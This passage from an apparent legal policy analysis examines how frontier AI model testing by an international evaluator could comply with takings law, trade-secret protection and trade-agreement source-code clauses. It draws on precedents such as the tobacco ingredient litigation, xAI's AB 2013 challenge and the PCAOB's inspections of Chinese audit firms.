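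In 1996, Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to give the state a list of every ingredient in each brand, ordered by amount. According to *Takings, trade secrets, and tobacco*, health officials could publish this information only if they had a "reasonable scientific basis" for thinking that publication could reduce health risks and the attorney general advised that it would not be an unconstitutional taking. Tobacco companies already reported ingredients to the federal government, which did not release them, as California Healthline's *Federal Appeals Court Overturns Mass. Law Allowing Health Officials To Disclose Ingredients* notes. The companies sued Massachusetts because they feared that competitors would copy their recipes.

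In 2002, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Boston, ruled two to one for the companies, with each judge writing a separate opinion. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

Judge Juan Torruella applied the *Penn Central* test and found that Massachusetts had given the companies nothing valuable in return for their secrets. He compared selling a legal product to building on one's own land, which the Supreme Court does not count as a government benefit (Tobacco Control Laws, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*, 2002). Monsanto, by contrast, had received a licence and a period of exclusive use. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but applied a stricter rule, under which a regulation is automatically a taking if it destroys all of a property's economic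 value, as publishing a trade secret does.

Judge Kermit Lipez dissented. He reasoned that only publication would destroy the secrets, since the state's regulations promised to keep the lists confidential once officials had them. He thought the companies should wait until the state proposed to publish specific information. According to the dissent, Torruella objected to the submission itself because it came without any guarantee of confidentiality. A testing law that guaranteed confidentiality would therefore satisfy Lipez and answer at least that objection from Torruella.

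The companies won an injunction rather than money (Holland & Knight, 2004). Massachusetts had provided no way to claim compensation, and the Tucker Act covers claims only against the United States. A developer may therefore have a better chance of blocking a state's disclosure law than a federal one.

### Training data: xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics, such as the datasets' sources, their size and any cleaning. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 29 December 2025. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies train their models.

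On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continued. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI had not identified any secret of its own, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter but had not alleged that its own datasets were unusual. Bernal criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

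Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will probably have to show why it would suffer more harm from a similar summary than they did.

xAI appealed on 17 March, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Meanwhile, the trial court has paused the case, and developers still have to publish their summaries. In its reply on appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources would tell rivals what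 data to collect. California answers that xAI still has not named a secret it would have to reveal. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so the constitutional question may remain open whoever wins.

xAI's best argument may concern its older models, because AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, two years before California passed it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, replies that AI regulation was in its infancy when xAI invested, so the company could not reasonably assume that no disclosure rules would follow. That reply will be less convincing for each year that governments leave the industry alone. It is a good reason to pass a testing law early, before developers can claim to have relied on its absence.

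Hattingh also suggests that disclosure to regulators, without publication, might serve some of the law's purposes. Confidential testing would work that way, so if xAI won, the ruling would threaten laws that require publication more than laws that require testing.

### The *Penn Central* test for two kinds of access

Suppose Congress passes a statute in 2028 that requires developers to have frontier models tested before selling them. An American developer trains a new model in 2029. An international evaluator with a legal duty of secrecy asks for six weeks of API access.

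A court would almost certainly find no taking, because the developer's claim is weak on all three factors. The developer knew about the rule before it trained the model, so it is in Monsanto's position after 1978. The economic impact is some staff time, computing power and perhaps a delay, and the company keeps its lead over competitors. The government's action looks like ordinary safety regulation, because nobody acquires the model.

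If the evaluator wants the weights in its own laboratory in Geneva, the expectations factor still favours the government, because the developer knew the rule when it trained the model. The economic impact is harder to assess. The developer keeps its own copy and can still sell the model, so it might lose almost nothing if the laboratory is secure. But investors might pay less for a company whose entire product is also stored on someone else's premises.

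The developer's best argument concerns the character of the action, because the government would be forcing the developer to hand over a complete copy of its product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that making raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government was a taking, without applying the *Penn Central* factors. The government had cited *Monsanto*, but Chief Justice John Roberts answered that Monsanto had received a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, while raisins are "a healthy snack" and selling them is not a special privilege.

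A developer would compare its model to the raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, and the government would compare it to the pesticides in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. The government's comparison is stronger for a model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon than for one that is merely large. A court could rule either way on compelled access to model weights, so Congress should expect to pay for it.

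If the developer never intends to sell the model, the argument from *Monsanto* largely fails for both kinds of access, because the developer has not asked for permission to sell and the government is giving it nothing in exchange for access. API testing would probably still survive the *Penn Central* test because it costs the company little, but compulsory transfer of the weights would be much harder to defend. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring a licence for large training runs, so that a developer would accept testing in return for permission to train.

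Testing on the developer's premises could also be a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. However, the Court said that the government may generally require reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit. Making access for testing a condition of a licence would therefore help with this problem too.

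### The promise of secrecy

As Blackmun explained, the owner of a trade secret loses it by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Disclosing it to an evaluator who has that duty preserves the secret, but publishing it, even to a small audience, permanently destroys it. A statute that requires developers to submit models to an evaluator should therefore state the duty explicitly and bind everyone who receives the results.

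A promise of confidentiality protects the developer, but it also increases what the government may have to pay. If the evaluator leaks the weights, or a later Congress decides to publish the evaluator's findings, a written guarantee like the one Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978 would make the developer's claim for compensation much stronger.

Musser suggests that lawmakers could exploit this by declining to promise permanent secrecy when a company submits information in return for a licence. The main doubt, which Musser also reports, is that some scholars think making a company give up its property rights to get a licence is itself unconstitutional. The suggestion also suits international testing badly, because a developer would fight much harder against an evaluator that had not promised permanent secrecy. Congress can keep most of the benefit by listing in advance the few findings that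 the evaluator may publish, such as whether a model passed, and promising secrecy for everything else.

The U.S. chemical weapons statute exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests, but it allows the government to share that information with the OPCW, other parties to the convention and committees of Congress. A 1999 executive order also lets the State Department, working with other agencies, decide whether disclosure is in the national interest. Under a similar law, an AI developer would worry most about disclosure to other parties to the convention, because one of them could be the home state of its closest competitor.

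### When an international body leaks

A company usually cannot sue an international organisation for leaking its secrets. The treaties that create these organisations normally give them and their staff immunity from national courts, so that member states cannot pressure them through lawsuits.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects confidential information through internal rules in its Confidentiality Annex. A state can designate information as confidential when it gives it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which classifies it by sensitivity and shows it only to staff who need it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. Inspectors may ask only for the information they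 need, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

If there is enough indication that someone has broken the OPCW's confidentiality rules, its director-general must investigate. The director-general can discipline employees and, for a serious breach, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the organisation itself "shall not be held liable" for what its staff disclose.

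A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. The annex does not let companies bring cases to the commission, nor does it expressly empower the commission to award damages. A company would have to persuade its government to take up the dispute, and might receive no money even if its government won. The commission appears never to have decided a dispute over industrial secrets, so it is unclear how well the process would work.

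The OPCW's confidentiality rules have not prevented every leak. An investigation it released in February 2020 found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality over the organisation's inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The leaked material was not a company's trade secret, but the case shows how little power an organisation has over former staff. An AI evaluator would have the same difficulty with a tester who left for a rival developer, and the secrets at risk would be more valuable.

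### Who pays under American law

Congress made the US government pay first when inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons steal an American company's trade secrets. Section 6713 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code treats anything the inspectors do under colour of the Chemical Weapons Convention as an act of the United States for a public purpose. Without this rule, a company would struggle to show that an inspector who stole its secrets had been acting for the US government.

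Suppose Congress copies this section into an AI testing statute, and a tester then steals a developer's weights and gives them to a company abroad. The developer would claim compensation in four steps:

1. It tells the State Department that it intends to sue, at least a year before filing its claim. During that year the government seeks redress by diplomacy and other means.
2. It sues the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity.
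3. It presents enough evidence to show, on its face, that the evaluator's staff took or divulged its information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove this.
4. If the government fails, it pays the developer out of the Treasury and tries to recover the money.

The government has several ways to recover the compensation it pays. It can sue the tester's home country in Washington, but only if the tester acted at that country's direction and the country refuses to reimburse the United States. The tester and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak face sanctions for at least ten years, including frozen assets and a ban on loans from American banks. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, such as a ban on arms sales, although the president can waive these for national security reasons. The United States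 may suspend the sanctions once it has been fully compensated. It can also refuse visas to the tester's spouse and young children.

If the tester sold the weights purely for private gain, no foreign state would owe anything under these rules. The United States could freeze any assets the tester and the buyer had within its reach, but taxpayers would probably bear most of the loss. The developer could also sue the foreign buyer in an American court without waiting a year, though it might have trouble collecting.

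The section would need some changes for AI. When judging whether the company has made its case, the court must consider whether similar technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. Such timing is reasonable evidence of a leak in a slow-moving industry, but AI developers often reach the same idea independently within months. Stolen weights would be easy to recognise if they were unaltered, but a stolen training method might be impossible to trace. The one-year wait is also longer than many frontier models stay competitive. The developer could still claim its past losses, but a small company might fail before it was paid.

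### World trade rules and EU law

Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let companies prevent others from dishonestly acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets. It also covers secret test data that governments require before approving certain new medicines and agricultural chemicals. Governments must protect this data against unfair commercial use, and may disclose it only if disclosure is necessary to protect the public or if they have taken steps to prevent such use.

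That second rule does not mention AI, but a treaty drafter could easily extend it to model testing. Its exception for protecting the public would suit an evaluator that needed to warn governments about a dangerous model. Because TRIPS binds states, a developer could not sue under it directly and would need its home state to bring a complaint.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 gives developers little help against an official order to disclose. It preserves rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities in the public interest, and treats acquiring a secret as lawful if EU or national law requires it. A developer in Europe therefore depends mainly on the confidentiality duty in article 78 of the AI Act for protection.

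### Designing compensation for AI testing

Musser thinks a procedure for claiming compensation is perhaps the most important safeguard for a disclosure law. Under the pesticide law, a company had to go through arbitration before it could ask a court for money. If an AI statute required the same, a judge would be less likely to strike it down or to reconsider the arbitrator's valuation.

*Monsanto* supports arbitration less firmly than Musser suggests. The Supreme Court told the company to go through arbitration first, but declined to decide whether the arbitration procedure was constitutional because no arbitration had yet taken place. The pesticide scheme also had an obvious payer, since a competitor that relied on Monsanto's data had to offer to pay for it. If an evaluator leaks a model, the people who benefit may be unknown or abroad, so an AI statute has to name somebody else to pay the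 award.

Arbitrators would also find a frontier model hard to value. Suppose a model would earn $6 billion in profit, spread evenly over 12 months, before a better one replaced it. A leak that cost the developer half its remaining profit would do $2.25 billion of damage after three months, but $750 million after nine. Either sum could bankrupt an international evaluator. For comparison, the OPCW's annual budget is under €100 million. The member states would have to guarantee the payments, or developers could pay into a common insurance fund. The home state should pay the developer first and recover the money from the fund, so the developer doesn't have to wait for other governments to agree.

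Letting companies redact their secrets is cheaper than compensating them. California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, allows redactions in the documents developers publish, and Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve against takings claims. Redaction works for public reports but not for testing, because a developer could remove information the evaluator needs. An international statute should allow redactions only in what the evaluator publishes or sends to governments, and let the evaluator challenge them.

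Governments could also argue in court that they owe no compensation. Musser points out that governments can sometimes take property without paying for it in an emergency, and that states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. These arguments might apply to urgent access to a model after an attack, but they are less convincing for routine tests of every new model. No court has yet applied them to AI.

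Preventing leaks is better than compensating developers for them, and the pesticide law contains a rule worth copying. The EPA needs a company's consent before giving its data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies. An AI statute could similarly forbid the evaluator to share a developer's secrets with anyone who works for another developer. It could also bar testers from joining a competitor for a year or two after they have examined a model's weights or training methods. The evaluator would have to pay them for that time, but this would cost far less than a single leak.

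## Trade agreements that restrict demands for source code

Many governments have promised, in the digital chapters of trade agreements, not to demand source code from foreign software companies. The best-known of these promises predate the sale of frontier models. These promises restrict what a country can demand when a foreign developer wants to sell a model there, but they don't restrict the developer's home state.

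### Three versions of the rule

USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has been in force since 2020. Article 19.16, as published in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), bars members from requiring access to source code owned by a person of another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Canada therefore may not make OpenAI hand over its code as a condition of selling a model to Canadians. A regulator or court may still require the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Under a footnote, disclosing the code to a regulator or court in this way does not harm its status as a trade secret.

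The second version began in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. US trade officials described the agreement as the first American one with such a clause, according to Covington's *TPP Holds Major Potential for Digital Services and Commerce* (2015). The United States pulled out in 2017, and the other countries kept the clause in a successor agreement, the CPTPP. Its members include Japan, Canada and Britain, and China applied to join in 2021. Article 14.17, reproduced in *Electronic Commerce* on the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal, covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It does not mention algorithms. It has no exception for a regulator's investigation, so it is stricter than USMCA for the software it covers.

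Article 207 of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement is the broadest of the three prohibitions because it bars demands for source code whether or not they are a condition of sale. But it still allows such demands from courts, competition authorities, and regulators that protect "public safety with regard to users online". It also confirms that the agreement's general and security exceptions apply to certification procedures, which resemble model testing more closely than anything in the other two texts.

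| Agreement | Whose software it protects | Does it cover algorithms? | When a regulator may still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA, article 19.16 | Owners from another member country | Yes, if the source code expresses them | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action |
| CPTPP, article 14.17 | Owners from another member country, for mass-market software only | Not mentioned | No exception for investigations |
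| EU-UK agreement, article 207 | British owners in the EU, and EU owners in Britain | Not mentioned | To protect online users' safety, enforce competition law, or certify products under the general exceptions |

As with TRIPS, a developer would need its home state to bring a complaint under these articles. A home state that had not joined an AI treaty might be willing to do so.

### API access, source code and weights

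None of the three articles restricts API access, because API access reveals no source code. Most tests of a model's capabilities could therefore go ahead.

The articles were meant to stop governments from demanding source code. An evaluator might want the training code, or the code for the safeguards, to find out why a model behaves as it does. Canada could not require OpenAI to provide this code under USMCA unless the exception applied. Britain could demand code from Mistral, a French developer, only under one of the exceptions in article 207.

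The CPTPP's restriction on source code demands covers a frontier model only if the model is mass-market software, a term the agreement's electronic commerce chapter does not define. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users sounds like a mass-market product, but its users never receive the software. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic has offered only to vetted organisations, is very hard to describe as mass-market.

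The least settled question is whether the articles protect model weights, and no trade tribunal appears to have ruled on it. A developer could argue that weights serve the same function as source code in an ordinary program, since they largely determine what the model does. If the articles exist to protect a software company's most valuable secret, it would be odd for them to cover a few thousand lines of code but not the weights.

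The argument against treating model weights as source code is that the term ordinarily means instructions that people write in a programming language and can read. People don't write weights, which look more like data, or the compiled program that a computer runs, than source code. This argument is probably stronger, because a tribunal would start from the term's ordinary meaning.

USMCA gives the developer a second argument because it also protects algorithms, which it defines as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". The model's architecture would probably qualify, but its weights would not. The architecture sets the sequence of multiplications and additions that the model follows to answer a question. The weights are the numbers used in those steps, and a different model can follow the same steps with different numbers. In addition, USMCA protects an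 algorithm only if the source code expresses it, and developers store weights in separate files.

An evaluator that received only the weights might have trouble running them, because it would need software that matches the architecture. The developer could supply the software as a compiled program, without the source code.

Governments could settle the question by agreement. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* mentions a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible result of the current USMCA review.

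### Is a routine test a "specific investigation"?

Most of the draft AI treaties would have evaluators test every model above a size threshold. A developer would argue that USMCA's exception does not cover this, because the word "specific" seems to apply to the whole list that follows it, and a rule covering every frontier model is general. The prohibition would also have little effect if a government could demand code from every developer by calling the demand an inspection.

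The government replies that "inspection" and "examination" are ordinary words for routine supervision. Officials inspect factories and examine banks without suspecting wrongdoing. A test can also be specific without being based on suspicion, if the order names one model, a purpose and a period.

Both arguments have some force, and the result probably depends on how the government writes its law. Article 19.16 forbids a rule that no model may go on sale until the developer has filed its source code. A government could much more easily defend a law under which a regulator orders access to a named model, explains why API access is not enough, and fines a developer that refuses. The European Commission's power to evaluate models under the AI Act works roughly like this. The EU also has no trade agreement with the United States containing a source-code clause, so American developers have no such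 clause to ask Washington to invoke.

The exception also covers disclosure to a "regulatory body" of a member country, and an international evaluator is not one. The national regulator would itself have to order the developer to disclose the code, and receive it. It could then appoint the evaluator as its contractor, under a statute that authorised the evaluator's staff to see the code and required them to keep it secret.

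A government that could not fit its demand into the exception might rely on national security. USMCA and the CPTPP let a member take measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. This leaves the judgement largely to the member, which could reasonably invoke the security exception for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The security exception in the EU-UK agreement is narrower, covering matters such as arms, nuclear material and international emergencies.

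### The American change of position

The United States was once a leading supporter of these clauses. According to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, Congress approved the objectives behind them by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. American negotiators proposed a similar rule in electronic commerce talks among about 90 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

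On 25 October 2023, US negotiators announced in Geneva that the Biden administration had withdrawn its support for that proposal. Congressional leaders and industry groups objected immediately (*USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023)). The Office of the US Trade Representative said that many countries, including the United States, were reconsidering their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold" (USTR (2023)). The withdrawal did not alter USMCA, so the United States, Mexico and Canada remained bound by article 19.16.

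The second Trump administration went back to demanding these clauses, now in bilateral agreements. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by an association of technology companies, reproduces them from ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. Only the partner gives up the right to demand source code, and only American companies and individuals benefit. CCIA lists no such clause in the looser deals with the EU, Britain, India and South Korea.

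These ten clauses cover more than USMCA does. They bar the partner from requiring an American company to provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Model weights are surely proprietary knowledge, so the clauses cover them whether or not they count as source code. But the exception for a specific investigation still mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. Under a literal reading, an Indonesian regulator investigating an American model could demand the training code but not the weights.

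Even a requirement to provide API access is less legally secure under this wording, because a developer could argue that it demands access to "a particular technology". The better answer is that the clause is about technology transfer, and someone who only receives a model's replies does not get the technology. But the Commerce Department treated API access as a release of technology when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, so the US government could make the developer's argument without contradicting itself.

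It is uncertain how many of the ten agreements will last. Each takes effect only after both sides have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement* reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said the country's agreement is no longer in force, after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 against the tariffs behind it. CCIA still included Malaysia in August. The agreements mostly let each side respond to a breach under its own law, after consultations where practicable. The Bangladesh agreement expressly allows the United States to bring back its 2025 tariff rates, although since the ruling the United States would need another legal basis for them.

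Indonesia must also consult the United States before concluding a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement could jeopardise essential American interests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including digital trade*. American officials could argue that this requirement covers a testing treaty that gives foreigners access to American models, although such a treaty is not obviously a digital trade agreement.

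### Protection from forced transfer, or a limit on regulation

The clauses address a real problem, which is that a government can make a foreign company hand over its code as a condition of entering the market, then pass the code to a local competitor. Australia's trade department (DFAT) explained the Pacific clause in these terms in its *Chapter Summary* (2016), which assured Australian suppliers that they would not have to give up valuable code to sell abroad. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) likewise presents USMCA's rule as valuable protection for intellectual property. CCIA (2025) argues that USMCA's digital rules have proved flexible enough to let governments change their laws as technology changes.

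Public Citizen, an American consumer group, describes the rules as an attempt by large technology companies to block domestic laws before anyone had passed them. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 Reversing Big Tech's Power Grab* warns that article 19.16 could impede efforts by the United States, Canada or Mexico, "individually or collectively", to regulate AI.

Critics of these agreements are right that they restrict routine inspection of source code before a sale, but overstate the effect on tests of a model's behaviour, which don't require the code. Forced transfer of source code is a greater concern with an international evaluator than with an ordinary regulator, because some of the evaluator's staff may be nationals of rival countries.

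A newer trade agreement, which the EU and Australia finished negotiating in March 2026, suggests a reasonable compromise. DFAT's *Digital Trade* (2026) contains its digital chapter, which may still change slightly before signature. Article 11.13 keeps the general ban on demanding source code, but preserves the right of regulators and "conformity assessment bodies", which check products against legal requirements, to access code "at any time" for an investigation, inspection or examination under domestic law. The article does not require these to be "specific", which makes routine testing much easier to defend. An international evaluator might also have this right if a government appointed it as a conformity assessment body.

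### When an AI treaty conflicts with a trade agreement

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties determines which of two successive treaties on the same subject applies. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. A developer's government might argue that article 30 does not apply because trade and AI safety are different subjects. That argument would be weak if the same order to a company carried out one treaty and violated the other.

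Suppose a 2028 treaty requires each party to obtain the source code of every frontier model sold in its territory and show it to an international evaluator. If the United States, Mexico and Canada all join, the new treaty prevails, and article 19.16 applies only as far as it is compatible with that treaty. Canada may then demand OpenAI's code for the evaluator. It still can't demand the code of an American accounting program, because the AI treaty doesn't require that.

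If Canada and Mexico join the AI treaty but the United States does not, the treaty prevails over USMCA only between Canada and Mexico. USMCA still governs between Canada and the United States, because it is the only one of the two treaties that both have joined. Canada would then have promised the other AI treaty parties that it will get OpenAI's code, and promised the United States that it will not demand the code. Article 30 does not release Canada from either promise. Unless an exception applies, Canada must break one of them, and it would probably break the AI treaty because most of its exports go to the United States.

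The same thing could happen to each of the ten governments that made source-code promises to the United States, if their agreements are in force. An AI treaty without the United States would therefore leave American developers protected in many of the countries that joined. The Monitor's concern about collective regulation is less serious, because the three USMCA governments could change the rule among themselves if they all wanted to regulate together.

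If two parties to the AI treaty later signed a trade agreement with a new source-code clause, that clause would prevail between them wherever it conflicted with the AI treaty, because it came later. Trade officials could therefore weaken the testing duty without meaning to.

An express override would remove most of these doubts. USMCA already has a model for one, since article 1.3 lets members take measures to comply with certain environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, even if those measures are inconsistent with the trade agreement. The three governments could add an AI treaty to the list by amendment. The AI treaty itself could contain terms such as these:

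- An order giving the evaluator access to a frontier model, as this treaty requires, does not breach any trade agreement between the parties.
- This applies to source code, algorithms, model weights and other proprietary technology, and to routine tests as well as investigations.
- The parties will state in any later trade agreement between them that it is subject to this treaty.
- No party may use the access to help its own companies or to restrict trade in disguise.

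The third term is needed because, under article 30, a later trade agreement normally prevails over an earlier treaty unless it states that it is subject to that treaty.

The AI treaty cannot override the rights that a country outside it holds under existing trade agreements. For developers from such a country, the treaty could require API access in every case and source code only where those agreements allow it. The evaluator would learn less about those developers' models, but the parties could test them without breaking their trade commitments.

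## China's bar on foreign inspectors, from audit firms to AI developers

For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from inspecting Chinese accounting firms that had registered for inspection under US law. It allowed the inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to ban Chinese companies' shares from US stock exchanges. No treaty gave the inspectors a right of entry, so the case shows that economic pressure can lead a firm's home state to admit foreign inspectors it had refused.

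### Two governments, one set of files

The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. A firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board and accept inspections, wherever the firm is based. Inspectors question the firm's staff and read its work papers, which record what the auditors checked and why they accepted the company's figures. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said in a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, that lawmakers included foreign firms because exempting them would have left a large loophole.

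China had several legal grounds for refusing foreign inspectors. In 2009, the China Securities Regulatory Commission, citing national security, issued rules that limited American access to audit documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Chinese authorities also relied on state-secrets law (DLA Piper, 2022). Since March 2020, article 177 of China's Securities Law has barred foreign regulators from investigating directly in China and anyone from sending securities records abroad without official approval.

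China was officially willing to cooperate, but according to the PCAOB (2021), Chinese authorities would let inspectors see work papers only under a cooperative agreement, and kept taking positions that prevented such agreements from being completed or fully carried out. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, which soon stalled. According to Hogan Lovells' *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S*, the CSRC said that it had provided papers on 14 companies by April 2020. In a reply published by China's State Council, the CSRC also objected that the PCAOB's account did not reflect China's efforts objectively.

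The accounting firms could not obey both governments. In December 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets and oversees the PCAOB, brought a case against five Chinese accounting firms, including the affiliates of the four largest accounting networks, for withholding work papers it wanted for fraud investigations. The firms said that handing them over would break Chinese law and could put their partners in prison.

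An SEC administrative judge, Cameron Elliot, ruled that the four large affiliates should be barred from practising before the commission for six months. Elliot had little sympathy for the firms and thought they had shown "gall" by building up their American business knowing that they might be unable to cooperate. The firms appealed, so the bar never took effect, and in 2015 each paid $500,000 to settle. A court might be similarly unsympathetic to an AI developer that signed a testing contract knowing that its home country forbade the tests.

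### The delisting threat

Punishing the accounting firms could not change China's position, and it would have left many listed companies without an auditor. The U.S. Congress therefore threatened the companies instead. Its *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* of December 2020 required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row "because of a position taken by an authority" abroad.

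That phrase separates a government's refusal from a firm's. If an accounting firm refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the U.S. Code lets the PCAOB suspend or revoke its registration. If a government obstructs the inspection, the firm's clients lose their listing, although they may have done nothing wrong. Under the act, a company can end a first ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected, but one more year without inspection then leads to a new ban of at least five years.

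In December 2021, the PCAOB first found that China was obstructing inspections. It named 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *SEC finalizes Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act rules*. Over 13 months, 15 of these firms had signed audit reports for 191 companies with a combined global market value of about $1.9 trillion. The SEC then began listing the companies at risk. By 13 December 2022 it had named 173, including Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

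Under the three-year rule, the bans would have started in 2024. A bill the Senate passed in June 2021 would have cut the period to two years and started the bans in 2023, so China was negotiating under a deadline that might move up.

### Two accounts of the August 2022 protocol

On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance. Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, said the agreement contained the first such detailed and specific commitments from China (Gensler 2022, *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations*). The SEC did not publish the text, reportedly because China asked it not to, and the two governments described the terms differently.

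| Issue | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of firms and audits | The PCAOB alone decides, without consulting China | The two sides communicate thoroughly to plan inspections |
| Work papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and pass them on |
| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to everyone involved in an audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
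| Sensitive data | No redactions, but inspectors view some personal data under a "view only" procedure | Special procedures apply under Chinese data laws |

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three conditions for complete access: the board's sole discretion over selection, unredacted papers and direct interviews. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* quotes the SEC's view that the agreement does not allow anyone to withhold or redact audit documents "for any reason". CSRC officials instead emphasised that papers would pass through the Chinese side, which they said would protect information security (China Daily (2022)).

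The two accounts can both be true, since the PCAOB could choose every file while Chinese officials delivered them. Each government could then tell its own public that it was in control. But the arrangement also gave China chances to delay. Hogan Lovells advised accounting firms not to answer American regulators without involving the CSRC or the ministry. It also noted that Chinese rules limit what a listed company may give its auditor, so some sensitive data might never reach the files the PCAOB could inspect. In AI testing, a home state could similarly promise an evaluator all of a developer's safety records after telling the developer to keep certain results out of them.

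### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

China required the American inspectors to work from Hong Kong. More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks there between September and November 2022, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and examined eight audits.

The PCAOB chose the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld from it, including audits of large state-owned companies. It started with five and added three during the visit, one of them because of information a firm disclosed on the first day. That is fairly good evidence that China did not control the selection. Chinese authorities handed over thousands of unredacted pages, transferred copies by two agreed deadlines, and arranged the interviews and testimony that the PCAOB asked for. The PCAOB did not report whether Chinese officials sat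 in on them.

On 15 December 2022, the board withdrew its 2021 finding, which stopped the count towards a trading ban. The board was judging its own access and had an interest in announcing success, but the inspection results make its decision more credible, because inspectors who saw only what Beijing wanted them to see would probably have found less. In May 2023, the board published reports identifying serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. That November, it announced fines totalling $7.9 million against three Chinese firms and several of their staff.

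Congress tightened the threat after China had given way. An amendment of 29 December 2022 cut the period before a ban from three years to two. It also extended the rule to obstruction by any foreign government, whereas the original act covered only obstruction by authorities in the place where the audit firm had an office. A company therefore can't escape the rule by hiring an auditor in Singapore if Beijing blocks access to that auditor's work.

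In 2023, the CSRC also replaced China's 2009 rules and dropped the requirement that on-site inspections rely mainly on Chinese regulators.

### The agreement in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspections in China and Hong Kong and had reported critical findings at every firm it had inspected. Botic also described a way for companies to avoid Chinese auditors. About 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States that year, and most of them used auditors outside China.

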